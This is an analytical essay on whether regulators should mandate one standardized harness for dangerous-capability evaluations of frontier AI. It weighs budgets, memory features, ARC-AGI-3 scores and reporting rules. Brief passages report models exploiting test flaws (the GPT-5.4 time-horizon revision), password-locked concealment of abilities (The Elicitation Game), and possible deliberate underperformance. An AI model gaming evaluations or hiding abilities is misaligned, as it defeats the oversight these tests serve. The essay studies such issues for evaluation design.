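Jake Taylor, who set up what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, made one of the most prominent recent appeals for "public, standardized testing tools" in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026). He wants the center to publish a set of evaluations alongside the government's classified ones. Federal agencies could then require sellers to supply evidence from those tests. Taylor now runs an AI company, Axiomatic AI, and wants the tools to include formal reasoning checks, so he may have a commercial interest as well as an institutional one.

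Taylor's main argument is about trust. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body, funded by the leading developers, that would test models before release. Taylor objects that this "places the measurement inside the institutions being measured". *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that the independence of the outside evaluators used by Anthropic and OpenAI has also been questioned. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has taken a strong interest in AI risk. A public harness would let sceptics check a result instead of trusting the tester. But they would still have to trust whoever wrote the harness, and Taylor supports the argument mainly by analogy with cryptography, where NIST develops standards in the open.

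Buyers have a more practical reason to require one harness, which is to treat bidders equally. They can enforce the requirement by refusing to buy from a company that won't be tested. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a Federation of American Scientists memo, proposes that the US Department of Defense replace vendor-led and ad hoc tests with one standardised framework and require vendors to take part before it awards a contract. But the memo also calls for tests that suit particular regions and missions, so its proposal would standardise testing within a purchase more than across the whole market.

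The argument from replication is that a result should hold up when someone else repeats the test, which rarely happens now. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that for 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than a 5 percent threshold in 51.9 percent of cases. An official harness with a fixed version would remove one reason for such differences and make the others easier to find.

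A shared harness could also help testers with little money. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), a working paper from the think tanks RAND and Interface, argues that governments and outside evaluators save money when tests are portable, meaning that different organisations can run them on their own machines. It adds that regulatory costs push the industry towards concentration, and that portability reduces this pressure. With a shared harness, a university could check a developer's result without first spending weeks rebuilding the developer's software.

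This argument for a required harness is weaker than it first appears, because none of these supporters asks for a strict rule of one harness with no alternative. Paskov and colleagues recommend software that works with any model and any agent design, which is closer to a shared evaluation framework than a single required harness. They also propose a standing EU taskforce of independent researchers to keep standards up to date, and warn that rigid standards could be harmful. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that third parties run a standard method for every score in a model release, but would let companies add a result from their own harness. Taylor does not specify a harness.

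### Would disclosure or advance registration do as well?

A less intrusive remedy is to let developers choose their setup but require them to publish it. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, proposes that the EU's AI Office maintain a public list of the points where developers make judgement calls, and that each developer record its decisions against that list. For example, OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested what GPT-6 Astra could do. This reduces the risk of missing a dangerous ability, but overstates the ability of a model that refuses tasks it could not have done. Under the proposal, the office could see which companies count refusals this way without ordering all of them to do the same.

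Others are developing practical tools for disclosure. In its guidance *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's ISED asks evaluators to document their metrics, datasets and protocols. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes a shared file format for results from HELM, lm-evaluation-harness and Inspect, so that readers can see where the results differ.

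But a developer that discloses its setup still benefits from having searched for it. If it tries ten setups and fully describes only the best one, it still gains 4.6 points, because readers also need to know about the other nine. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5 percent of results lacked at least one basic setting that another tester would need. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the outsiders provided 16.6 percent of these settings and the developers provided none. A legal duty to disclose would probably improve on these voluntary reports, but it would have to cover the code itself, since the same stated configuration produced the 22-point gaps in SafetyRepro. Even then, a regulator with five complete descriptions would have to rerun the tests to learn how much the differences affected the scores.

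Advance registration deals with the search more directly, because the tester publishes the full setup before the test and cannot switch to a better one after seeing the result. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes it for research that studies AI agents as experimental subjects. Its example is anchoring, the tendency to shift an estimate towards a number seen earlier. Across 2,430 setups, the results ranged from strong human-like anchoring to strong anchoring in the opposite direction, so a researcher could have supported almost any conclusion by choosing which results to report.

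There is some evidence from psychology that registration helps. Vaccaro cites a large replication project in which 97 percent of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36 percent of the repeats did. Registered studies have since tended to report smaller effects and more null results, as one would expect if registration limits selective reporting. Registration does take some extra work, and *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that it can cause stress and lengthen projects, although researchers who have used it generally recommend it.

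AI developers could evade registration more easily than psychologists, because another test run takes "seconds and pennies", as Vaccaro puts it, and they can do it on their own computers, where no registry can count the attempts. A developer could try ten setups privately and then register the best one. Vaccaro's template includes a disclosure of how many prompts and models researchers tried beforehand, but a regulator would have trouble checking it.

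An outsider could fix this by running the registered setup once, on tasks the developer has not seen. This would remove any part of the 4.6 points that came from luck on the practice questions, leaving any part that came from a setup suited to the model, which a tester worried about under-elicitation would want to keep. A required harness needs much the same protection. Unless the rule also fixes the number of runs or gives the test to someone else, a developer can run the official harness ten times, or try ten versions of the model, and report the best result.

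Registration with unseen tasks could therefore prevent most self-serving choices of setup without a common harness, but it would not test every model under the same conditions. Even honest developers could register setups with different tools and budgets, and a regulator comparing their scores would not know how much of the difference came from the models. The best reason to require a shared harness is to let regulators make that comparison.

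## The case against a fixed harness

Opponents of a required harness mostly accept that a fair comparison needs common conditions, but they object that regulators often need to know the most a model can do. An official harness that allows too little memory, time or money can make a dangerous model look safe. They therefore want testers to choose the harness that fits the claim they are testing.

### OpenAI's three claims

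OpenAI's May 2026 playbook for outside evaluators contains the fullest version of this argument. It matches a harness to each kind of claim that a test can support.

| Claim | Suitable harness | What the tester should report |
|---|---|---|
| A system can do a certain kind of task when the setup draws out its best work | The strongest setup that a capable user could reasonably build, including tools and budget | The setup, its cost, and why it is a credible stand-in for the claimed ability |
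| One system does better than another | One shared harness, or a fixed group of harnesses chosen in advance, with the same tasks, scoring and budget | The shared setup, its cost and its known limitations |
| A system's safeguards withstand attack | A setup built to produce the strongest credible attack by the relevant kind of attacker | The safeguards, the method of attack, the harness and the budget |

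OpenAI accepts standard harnesses for comparing models. It approves of METR's work on the length of tasks AI agents can complete, because METR uses the same tasks, scoring and small set of harnesses for every model in a batch. METR also retested the models when it moved to a new evaluation framework. But OpenAI objects to using a standard harness to estimate the most a model can do. For claims about ability, it writes, "avoidable under-elicitation is a measurement failure". If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the tester should report it as a lower bound. Safeguard testers also need to be free to choose their harness, because attackers choose their own tools.

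OpenAI has an interest in the outcome because it would be subject to any rule about harnesses. It also asks outside evaluators to run its models at least once in Codex, its own harness. The request is sensible because customers use the models in Codex, and a better harness tends to make a model look more dangerous. But it also makes OpenAI's own product part of the test of its models. The argument against a fixed harness is more persuasive because much of the evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has no model to sell.

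### What larger budgets reveal

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that the models must attack. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a small company's network, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A regulator whose harness stopped at 10 million tokens would have seen every model fail.

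The figure of up to 59 percent that OpenAI cites for a tenfold increase in budget comes from AISI's range tests and is the largest gain, not the typical one, although performance was still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, an AISI paper by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), reports more varied results for The Last Ones. Three of the five models tested were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had stopped improving, probably because the later steps were beyond it, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, had levelled off at a high score. The same budget can therefore be ample for one model and too small for another.

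Working with the security company Irregular, AISI found a similar effect on shorter hacking tasks. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. The tasks came from private test sets, and AISI warns that the samples were too small for precise success rates.

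These gains also change how fast AI seems to be improving. AISI estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human expert time, that the model completes 80 percent of the time. For the most advanced models, the estimate rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gain more from the extra tokens, so the upward trend in time horizons over the past year is about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget. An official harness with a small fixed token budget would understate both what the best models can do and how quickly they are improving.

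AISI still uses the 2.5-million-token limit and a simple harness to compare models over time, though its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this understates their abilities. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. For the ranges, where it wants to know how far a model can get, it allows up to 100 million tokens. OpenAI makes a similar distinction between comparisons and claims about ability.

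Larger budgets do not help everywhere. McFadyen and colleagues ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Each model made ten attempts at every task and could submit many answers within an attempt. In half of the attempts, the model received feedback from the harness on whether each answer was right. The researchers compared scores at the budget testers normally use with scores at a much larger one.

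| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
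| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The gains in software were small partly because testers already use large token budgets there. AISI puts the improvement on the two software benchmarks at about 25 percent when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. But on HealthBench, every model stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens, so a regulator that required 10 million would waste money.

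The value of feedback also depended on the task. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model resubmit added 25.2 points with feedback on whether its answer was right, and 9.3 points without it. A hacker usually finds out whether an attack has worked, while a scientist with an unsolved problem may not. A tester has to know which situation the test is meant to represent before choosing whether the harness gives feedback.

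But McFadyen and colleagues obtained all the results in the table with one simple harness for every model. Their evidence counts against a small budget, and a regulator could easily set a larger one while still requiring a single harness. Opponents of a fixed harness need evidence that different models need different software.

### Memory and the ARC-AGI-3 scores

OpenAI offers its own cyber ranges as an example. The GPT-5.5 system card, which describes the tests OpenAI ran before release, lists 15 attack scenarios. The model gets 16 attempts at each and passes if any attempt succeeds. The playbook reports that GPT-5.5 does better on these ranges when the harness uses compaction. Without it, a long attack outgrows the context window, and the harness must cut the attack short or drop details that the model will need later.

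More detailed evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, deliberately used a plain harness with no features specific to any company. GPT-5.6 Sol scored so badly in it that OpenAI investigated. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identifies two causes:

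- The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time.
- Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest messages, and the model lost its early observations too.

OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, as it does in ChatGPT and Codex. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

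ARC Prize later tested a newer model in two harnesses itself. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 percent in the standard harness and 99.9 percent in one that preserved the model's reasoning and used compaction. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 100 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November.

| Model | Who ran the test | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory features |
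|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | OpenAI | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize | 62.7% | 99.9% |

GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $26,098 in the standard harness and $18,817 in the adapted one, so a bigger budget does not explain its higher score in the adapted harness. The standard harness also made the reasoning setting look far more important than it was. The model scored from 17.5 to 62.7 percent there, depending on how much reasoning the tester requested, but between 96.7 and 99.9 percent at all six settings in the adapted harness.

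In response to OpenAI's July results, ARC Prize said that a standard approach without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize also thinks a truly general AI should be able to solve the games with only the notes it chooses to keep. That is reasonable to measure, but someone who wants to know what customers or criminals could do with GPT-6 Astra should use the higher score, because those users would have the memory features.

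This is better evidence against a single harness than the budget experiments, because the missing feature belongs to one company. The adapted harness passes the model's reasoning from one request to the next through OpenAI's own service, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read. A regulator could add compaction to a neutral harness, but it could not add this feature for every model without each developer's help. Puzzle games do not test for danger, but the memory problem should also matter in a long cyberattack, where the model has to remember what it tried on one machine when it reaches the next.

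The same episode shows how varying the harness can mislead readers. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra with the 99.9 percent figure. ARC Prize's list of results shows GPT-5.6 at 7.78 percent and GPT-6 at 99.95 percent in the same column. A reader could attribute the whole 92-point gap to progress between the two models, although GPT-6 Astra scored 37 points lower in the standard harness.

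### How AISI looks for a model's best performance

If testers may adapt the harness, they need some protection against fooling themselves. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes the checklist that the institute's teams follow. They first establish a baseline, so they can tell whether a change helped, and decide how to analyse the results. They run a pilot study before the full experiment. They then look for glaring failures, check that the model is using its tools properly and work through prompting methods, such as asking it to reason step by step. They report failed changes as well as successful ones, which saves colleagues from repeating them.

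AISI also adjusts its tests to different attackers. A skilled group with plenty of computing power could build a system of cooperating agents, while a beginner might only type questions into a chatbot. A single official harness could represent only one of these attackers.

The most important protection is to keep the tasks used for adjustment separate from those used for the final score. NAAIMES calls failing to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and refers evaluators to AISI's protocol for details of its three-way split. Even an honest tester who tries ten prompts will pick one that did well on the practice tasks partly by luck, and that luck will not carry over to new tasks.

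METR (2024) adds a rule for failures during the final test. It distinguishes real bottlenecks, which reflect the model's limits, from spurious ones, such as a broken tool. Testers may fix a spurious bottleneck and run the task again, or count the task as a success. They should try hard to overcome real bottlenecks on the practice tasks, but a real bottleneck in the final test counts as a failure. Without this rule, a tester could keep helping the model until it succeeded.

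Splitting the tasks makes the final score less certain. AISI's set of short hacking exercises has 71 tasks, so a final group containing a quarter of them would have about 18. If a model solved half of those, the standard error would be √(0.5 × 0.5 / 18), or about 12 percentage points. A score that uncertain is a poor basis for a legal threshold. NAAIMES treats its percentages as a rule of thumb for this reason, and a tester with a larger collection can reserve more tasks for the end.

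### A dangerous model below the threshold

AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5 percent of hacking tasks with 2 million tokens and might solve 30 percent with 50 million. Suppose a law imposes extra safeguards on any model that solves at least 20 percent, and the official harness stops at 10 million tokens. If each doubling of the budget adds the same number of points, as AISI found, the success rate at a budget of *B* million tokens is

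success rate = 5 + 5.4 × log₂(*B* / 2)

At 10 million tokens, the model scores about 17.5 percent, which is below the threshold. It would cross the threshold at roughly 14 million tokens. The developer has followed the rule, can release the model without the extra safeguards, and will truthfully report that the model passed the official test.

An attacker can go past 10 million tokens. AISI's average attempt cost about $10 with a limit of 50 million tokens. If the model succeeds 30 percent of the time at that price, each success costs the attacker about $33. The attacker would also need a harness that makes the extra tokens useful, such as one with compaction, but anyone can get one from Codex or Inspect.

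The opposite error is to restrict a model that is less dangerous than it looks. Generous tests can exaggerate a model's abilities. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions and counted the best, and scores on most benchmarks fell when they counted only the first or last answer. AISI's ranges have no active defenders. A model may also cheat. OpenAI reports that METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, then at about 6 after excluding successes that exploited flaws in the tests. A mistaken restriction delays a useful product, costs the developer money and keeps the model from people who would use it to find and repair security flaws.

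To see how the two errors trade off, imagine 100 models, of which 30 are dangerous. The numbers are invented:

| | Official harness | More generous harness |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that it catches | 18 | 27 |
| Dangerous models that it misses | 12 | 3 |
| Harmless models that it wrongly restricts | 7 | 14 |

The generous harness catches nine more dangerous models and wrongly restricts seven more harmless ones. It is the better choice as long as missing a dangerous model does at least 78 percent as much harm as restricting a harmless one (7 divided by 9). In a test for serious cyberattacks, missing a dangerous model probably does many times more harm.

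The errors also differ in how likely anyone is to correct them. A developer whose model is wrongly restricted has the money and the motive to challenge the result with further tests. When a dangerous model passes, neither the developer nor the regulator has much reason to question the result, so the mistake may stay hidden until someone misuses the model.

Failures of this kind do affect real decisions. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as "High" but not "Critical" for cyber risk, partly because the model did not produce a complete working attack on well-protected software. OpenAI ran that test with a specialised research harness and a large budget, so the failure is more informative than one in a basic setup. But AISI, which tested the same model on other tasks, found that performance was still rising at the test limits of 50 million tokens for short tasks and 100 million for cyber ranges.

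### Replies from supporters of a fixed harness

Supporters can answer that a fixed harness need not be weak. A regulator could include compaction, allow many attempts and set the budget at 50 million tokens. At AISI's average of $10 per attempt, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550, which any leading developer could afford. AISI is also working on "minimum informative budgets", which would be based on the point where a model stops solving new tasks. This reply deals with most of the evidence on budgets but less well with ARC-AGI-3, although a regulator could adopt an option from OpenAI's own table: a fixed group of harnesses, with one suited to each developer's memory features.

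The regulator would also have to keep updating the harness, since newer models make better use of large budgets. Each update would make new results incomparable with earlier ones unless someone retested the old models, as METR did.

Another reply is that freedom to choose a harness only helps testers who can use it. AISI describes elicitation as "part science, part craft" and says that current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. Outside evaluators may also lack time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. They warn that limited time and access make it easier to miss dangerous abilities. A team in that position might get a better result from a strong official harness than from one it built in a hurry.

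Some abilities may stay hidden in any harness. *The Elicitation Game* trained models to conceal an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to draw it out without the password. Further training worked best, and it was the only method that worked on the models with the strongest concealment. Real models may not hide abilities in this way, but the experiment suggests that a regulator worried about concealment should ask for permission both to retrain the model and to use any harness it chooses.

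The most serious reply is that developers have much less reason to look for faults in a harness when a low score benefits them. OpenAI studied its harness settings closely after a disappointing score on a public ranking, but a low score on a danger test spares a company expense and delay. Voluntary effort has been uneven. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's admission that some of its evaluations "lacked some basic elicitation techniques", though Anthropic believed the effect was small. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, compared what eight developers had published about their elicitation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described methods such as extra attempts and tools. The institute found no mention of such methods from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

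The other five companies may have done work that they did not publish. Even so, a regulator who leaves the harness to developers cannot assume that they will look for a model's most dangerous abilities. Under the EU's code, signatories are asked for state-of-the-art elicitation, but an official would find it hard to prove that a company had not tried hard enough. It is much easier to check whether the company ran a named harness with a budget of 50 million tokens.

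## Proposals that combine a required baseline with other tests

An official can easily check whether a company ran a named harness, but that harness may miss much of what a model can do. Several proposals, which amount to five different rules, try to address this by standardising one part of the process, such as a single official run or the format of the report, and letting the tester decide the rest.

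| Rule | What the developer or tester must do | Who chooses the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Two scores | Run the official harness and the strongest available setup, report both scores and explain the gap | The regulator for one score, the tester for the other |
| Panel | Run every model in the same small group of harnesses | The regulator |
| Shared records | Report every test in a common format | The tester |
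| Equivalence | Use any harness shown to agree with the official one | The tester, within a set tolerance |
| Declared assumptions | List and justify everything the conclusion depends on | The tester, subject to expert review |

### An official score and a best score

ARC Prize has adopted the two-score rule for its puzzle games. After GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard harness and 99.9 percent in the adapted one, ARC Prize promised to report both kinds of result from then on. It uses the standard harness to compare models through the same minimal interface, and the adapted one to measure how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed. The blog post *toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggested a similar arrangement for the scores that companies publish when they launch a model.

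OpenAI asks outside evaluators to run its models at least once in Codex, which is a weaker version of this rule. METR (2026) received a Codex setup guide for outside assessors when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. A run in Codex gives a floor for OpenAI's models, but regulators would have no common baseline if every developer chose its own product.

A regulator can use the score from the official harness to compare models and the score from a stronger setup to look for dangerous abilities. If one developer's models always gain far more from the stronger setup than other developers' models do, the official harness probably suits them badly and needs an update. To explain a gap between the two scores, the tester can remove one feature of the stronger setup at a time and run the test again.

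It is hard to tell which setup is strongest, because a developer's own harness is not always the best one for its models. *scBench-Long* (2026) gave models three attempts at each of 21 biology problems, both in their makers' harnesses and in a shared harness called PI. Claude Opus 4.8 solved six problems in at least two of the three attempts in Anthropic's Claude Code, and three in PI. But GPT-5.4 solved six problems at least once in PI and only one in OpenAI's Codex. These numbers are small, and GPT-5.4 solved none of its six PI problems more than once. ARC-AGI-3 provides a clearer case. Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2 percent to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia, according to The Next Web.

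A developer that wants a low score on a danger test could also submit a mediocre setup and call it the strongest. The rule would therefore work better if an outside tester produced the second score, with the developer's advice.

### A panel of harnesses

Zhang and colleagues accept two ways of comparing models. In a locked protocol, the tester runs every model in one specified harness. This produces a clean ranking that holds only for that harness. In a factorial protocol, the tester runs every model in every harness on the same tasks to see whether the ranking changes. The smallest valid version has two models and two harnesses. The tester must keep the task order, computing environment, scoring script, model settings and stopping rules the same. The harnesses must differ in a way that could plausibly affect the result, such as how they shorten the history.

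Their own experiment shows what a locked protocol can hide. These are the percentages of 100 coding problems that each model solved, averaged over two runs:

| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | **55.0** | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | **59.0** | 60.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | **65.5** |

Each of these harnesses ranked a different model first, so the top model would have depended on which harness a regulator locked. But some of the leads are too small to trust. Kimi led GPT-5.4 by half a point in the improved harness, and the two tied at 59 in the first run.

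Zhang and colleagues want testers who use a factorial protocol to report how much each model's score varies between harnesses, how much scores vary between models within each harness, and how many pairs of models change places. They also recommend a measure of the model-harness interaction, the part of a score that comes from a particular harness suiting one model better than another:

η²ₚ = *SS*(interaction) / [*SS*(interaction) + *SS*(error)]

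*SS* stands for a sum of squares, the usual measure of variation in this kind of analysis. The result runs from 0 to 1, and a high value means the interaction is large compared with the random variation between runs. The measure tends to be too high in small grids. A large interaction does not always reverse a ranking, so testers should also report any reversals.

A panel rule would require the factorial protocol. OpenAI's playbook allows a similar approach for comparing systems, using a fixed set of harnesses chosen in advance to get reasonably strong results from all of them. OpenAI thinks a custom harness for every task and system would draw out ability even better, but is currently impractical.

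Research gives some support to using several harnesses. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) compared harnesses across four models, with three problems each, and concluded that none was best in every case. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which covers ten models, seven harnesses and 274 tasks, compared choosing one harness for all the models with choosing one for each. It made both choices on practice tasks and tested them on different ones. Choosing a harness for each model increased the share of tasks that earned full credit in all 20 repetitions of the experiment.

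A regulator would still have to choose the harnesses for the panel. Three similar harnesses would add cost but little information, so it makes sense to vary how much work the harness does for the model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) defines three such levels. When the harness takes every critical step, the models' scores come out almost the same. When the model does everything, the scores differ, but they mix bad decisions with clerical failures, such as failing to copy a long record correctly. The middle level leaves the model one important decision, whether to retry or skip after a fault.

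*When Agents Fail* (2026) suggests a way to spot a harness that puts some models at a disadvantage. The method divides each model's score in a harness by the same model's best score in any harness on the panel, then combines these ratios with a geometric mean, which falls sharply if even one ratio is very low. A panel can still underestimate what a model can do, because a harness that wasn't included might produce a higher score.

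### Shared records with a free choice of harness

Zhang and colleagues ask researchers and benchmark designers to disclose the harness behind each score rather than agree on a single one, though they endorse locked harnesses as one valid method. Any standard harness contains design choices that suit some models better than others. Customers also benefit from improvements in harnesses, which Zhang and colleagues consider large, but a test with a locked harness doesn't measure them. They doubt that companies would all adopt one harness, because companies compete on this software.

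Zhang and colleagues propose a Harness Card, a form that accompanies each score. It covers the computing environment and limits, the tools, the handling of context, the rules for retrying and stopping, the logs, the checks on the model's work, and the permissions. A reader can compare two cards to see where the tests differed. Zhang and colleagues concede that disclosure alone may not stop a developer from deliberately choosing a harness that makes its model look better, and they leave it to the field to decide how to balance disclosure with locking the harness.

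Others have developed fuller reporting standards. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, offer a checklist for reports on tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, written after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report should state:

- which threat the test concerns, and what result would show that the ability is present or absent
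- how many questions there were and how the testers graded them
- the exact model version, the active safeguards and the elicitation methods
- the average or best score, its uncertainty, and results under other test conditions
- how human experts did on the same test, or why there is no human comparison
- what the developer concluded, what evidence would prove it wrong, and how long staff had to interpret the results before release

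The items on elicitation and other test conditions cover the harness. McCaslin and colleagues cite a case that shows why these items are useful. OpenAI converted ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice biology test, to an open-ended format to make it harder and more realistic. This may have improved the test, but a reader who missed the change would wrongly compare the score with older ones.

If a detail would help an attacker, developers can leave it out of the public report, give it to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. Outsiders can also use STREAM to grade reports, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares recent releases against it. But STREAM grades the quality of the reporting, so a weak test in a poor harness could get full marks if the developer described it well.

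STREAM applies to one report at a time, whereas Evaluation Cards combines results from many sources. This system produced Reuel and colleagues' figures on missing settings. It converts logs from different evaluation frameworks into one format and adds information about the benchmark and the model. It then shows whether someone else could rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether scores from different setups or organisations differ. A researcher sees which settings differ, while an official can choose a plain-language summary, such as a note that nobody documented how the tester prompted the model.

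Evaluation Cards calls for more information about tests of agents, including the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. Reuel and colleagues found that every agent result in their collection lacked the plan and the limits. The median benchmark had 10.7 percent of the documentation they looked for. Evaluation Cards shows these gaps but has no grades or pass mark, so a regulator would have to add penalties.

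*Frontier AI Auditing* takes a similar approach to whole audits. It recommends a standard process and report structure, but would let auditors choose their methods and define their own measures, so that they don't simply check the tests a company prefers. It also argues that public reports are probably not enough, because many important details are legitimately confidential. It proposes that auditors see those details and publish their conclusions.

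Shared records would help a regulator find out why two scores differ, but the regulator would need new runs under common conditions to measure how much of the gap each difference in setup caused.

### Proving that another harness agrees

Under an equivalence rule, a developer could use its own harness after showing that it gives nearly the same results as the official one. Regulators in some other fields accept alternative test methods on similar terms. The developer would not have to maintain two systems, and the regulator would still get comparable scores.

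ARC Prize uses a related check for outside submissions, although it compares task sets instead of harnesses. Its testing policy is to accept a new score only if the system does about as well on hidden tasks as on public ones. The permitted gap is 10 percentage points for the first version of the benchmark, 3 for the second and 15 for the third, because the relative difficulty of the two sets varies. A regulator would similarly need to set a separate tolerance for each test.

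Proving close agreement takes many tasks. Suppose a model attempts *n* tasks in both harnesses, and *q* is the share of tasks that it solves in one harness but not in the other. Even if the two overall scores turn out identical, the 90 percent confidence interval for the true difference is roughly

±1.645 × √(*q* / *n*)

If *q* is 20 percent, the 71 tasks in AISI's collection of short hacking exercises would give an interval of about 9 points either way. To show agreement within 3 points, the developer would need about 600 tasks. It might also have to repeat the comparison for each new model, since two harnesses that agree for one model can disagree for the next.

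The rule also excludes the harnesses that a tester looking for dangerous abilities would most want to use. The adapted ARC-AGI-3 harness would fail the rule because it raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 points. For these tests, a regulator could make the rule one-sided and accept any harness that draws out at least as much ability as the official one. Developers still could not switch to a weaker harness.

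### Declared assumptions

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that developers who use tests to argue that a model is safe should publish the assumptions behind that argument and justify them to outside experts. It does not require any particular tool. Barnett and Thiergart both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI.

For an existing model, they identify three main assumptions: the testers have thought of all the relevant ways the model could cause harm, a model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real dangerous ones, and the testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. The choice of harness mostly affects the third, so a developer with a low score would have to explain why a better harness would not have changed the conclusion. Predictions about future models need further assumptions, for example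 that warning signs appear early enough for testers to catch them.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify assuming that their elicitation is adequate when the concern is human misuse. Testers would need better access than the public, such as a version of the model without safety training and permission to train it further. When the concern is a model that causes harm on its own initiative, Barnett and Thiergart do not see how anyone could currently justify that assumption, partly because the model might underperform on purpose.

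This makes the proposal flexible about methods, but regulators could still halt development if a test revealed unacceptable danger or if the experts found the justifications inadequate. Since Barnett and Thiergart believe that many of the assumptions cannot be justified well today, strict enforcement could stop some projects regardless of their test scores. A more lenient regulator could treat an unjustified assumption as a reason for more testing. Either way, much would depend on the experts, who might disagree about which justifications are adequate.

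### Two models under three rules

Scores for two current models show how the rules differ in practice. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) gives their scores in the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The higher scores are from ARC Prize's results page, which does not name the harness, though it is presumably the adapted one.

| Model | Standard harness | Best score |
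|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

Imagine that the games tested a dangerous ability, and that a law imposed extra safeguards on any model scoring 75 percent or more.

**Two scores.** Claude leads by 8.7 points in the official harness, while GPT leads by 2.3 points on best scores. Only Claude passes the threshold on its official score, but both models pass on their best scores. OpenAI would have to explain a gap of 29.7 points between its two scores, and Anthropic a gap of 18.7. The regulator would know how the models compare in the official harness and that both have the ability being tested. It could not attribute GPT's 2.3-point lead to the model alone, because the adapted harness relies on each developer's own memory features.

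**Panel.** Suppose the regulator adds a third harness, a neutral one with compaction, in which GPT scores 88 percent and Claude 86 (both figures are invented). GPT would then lead in two of the three harnesses, but Claude would have the higher average, 87.6 against 86.1, so the regulator would need to decide in advance how to combine the scores. It would learn that compaction, which any neutral harness could include, accounts for 17.7 points of GPT's gain. It could also calculate that GPT gains 11 points more than Claude from the adapted harness: (100 − 70.3) − (97.7 − 79).

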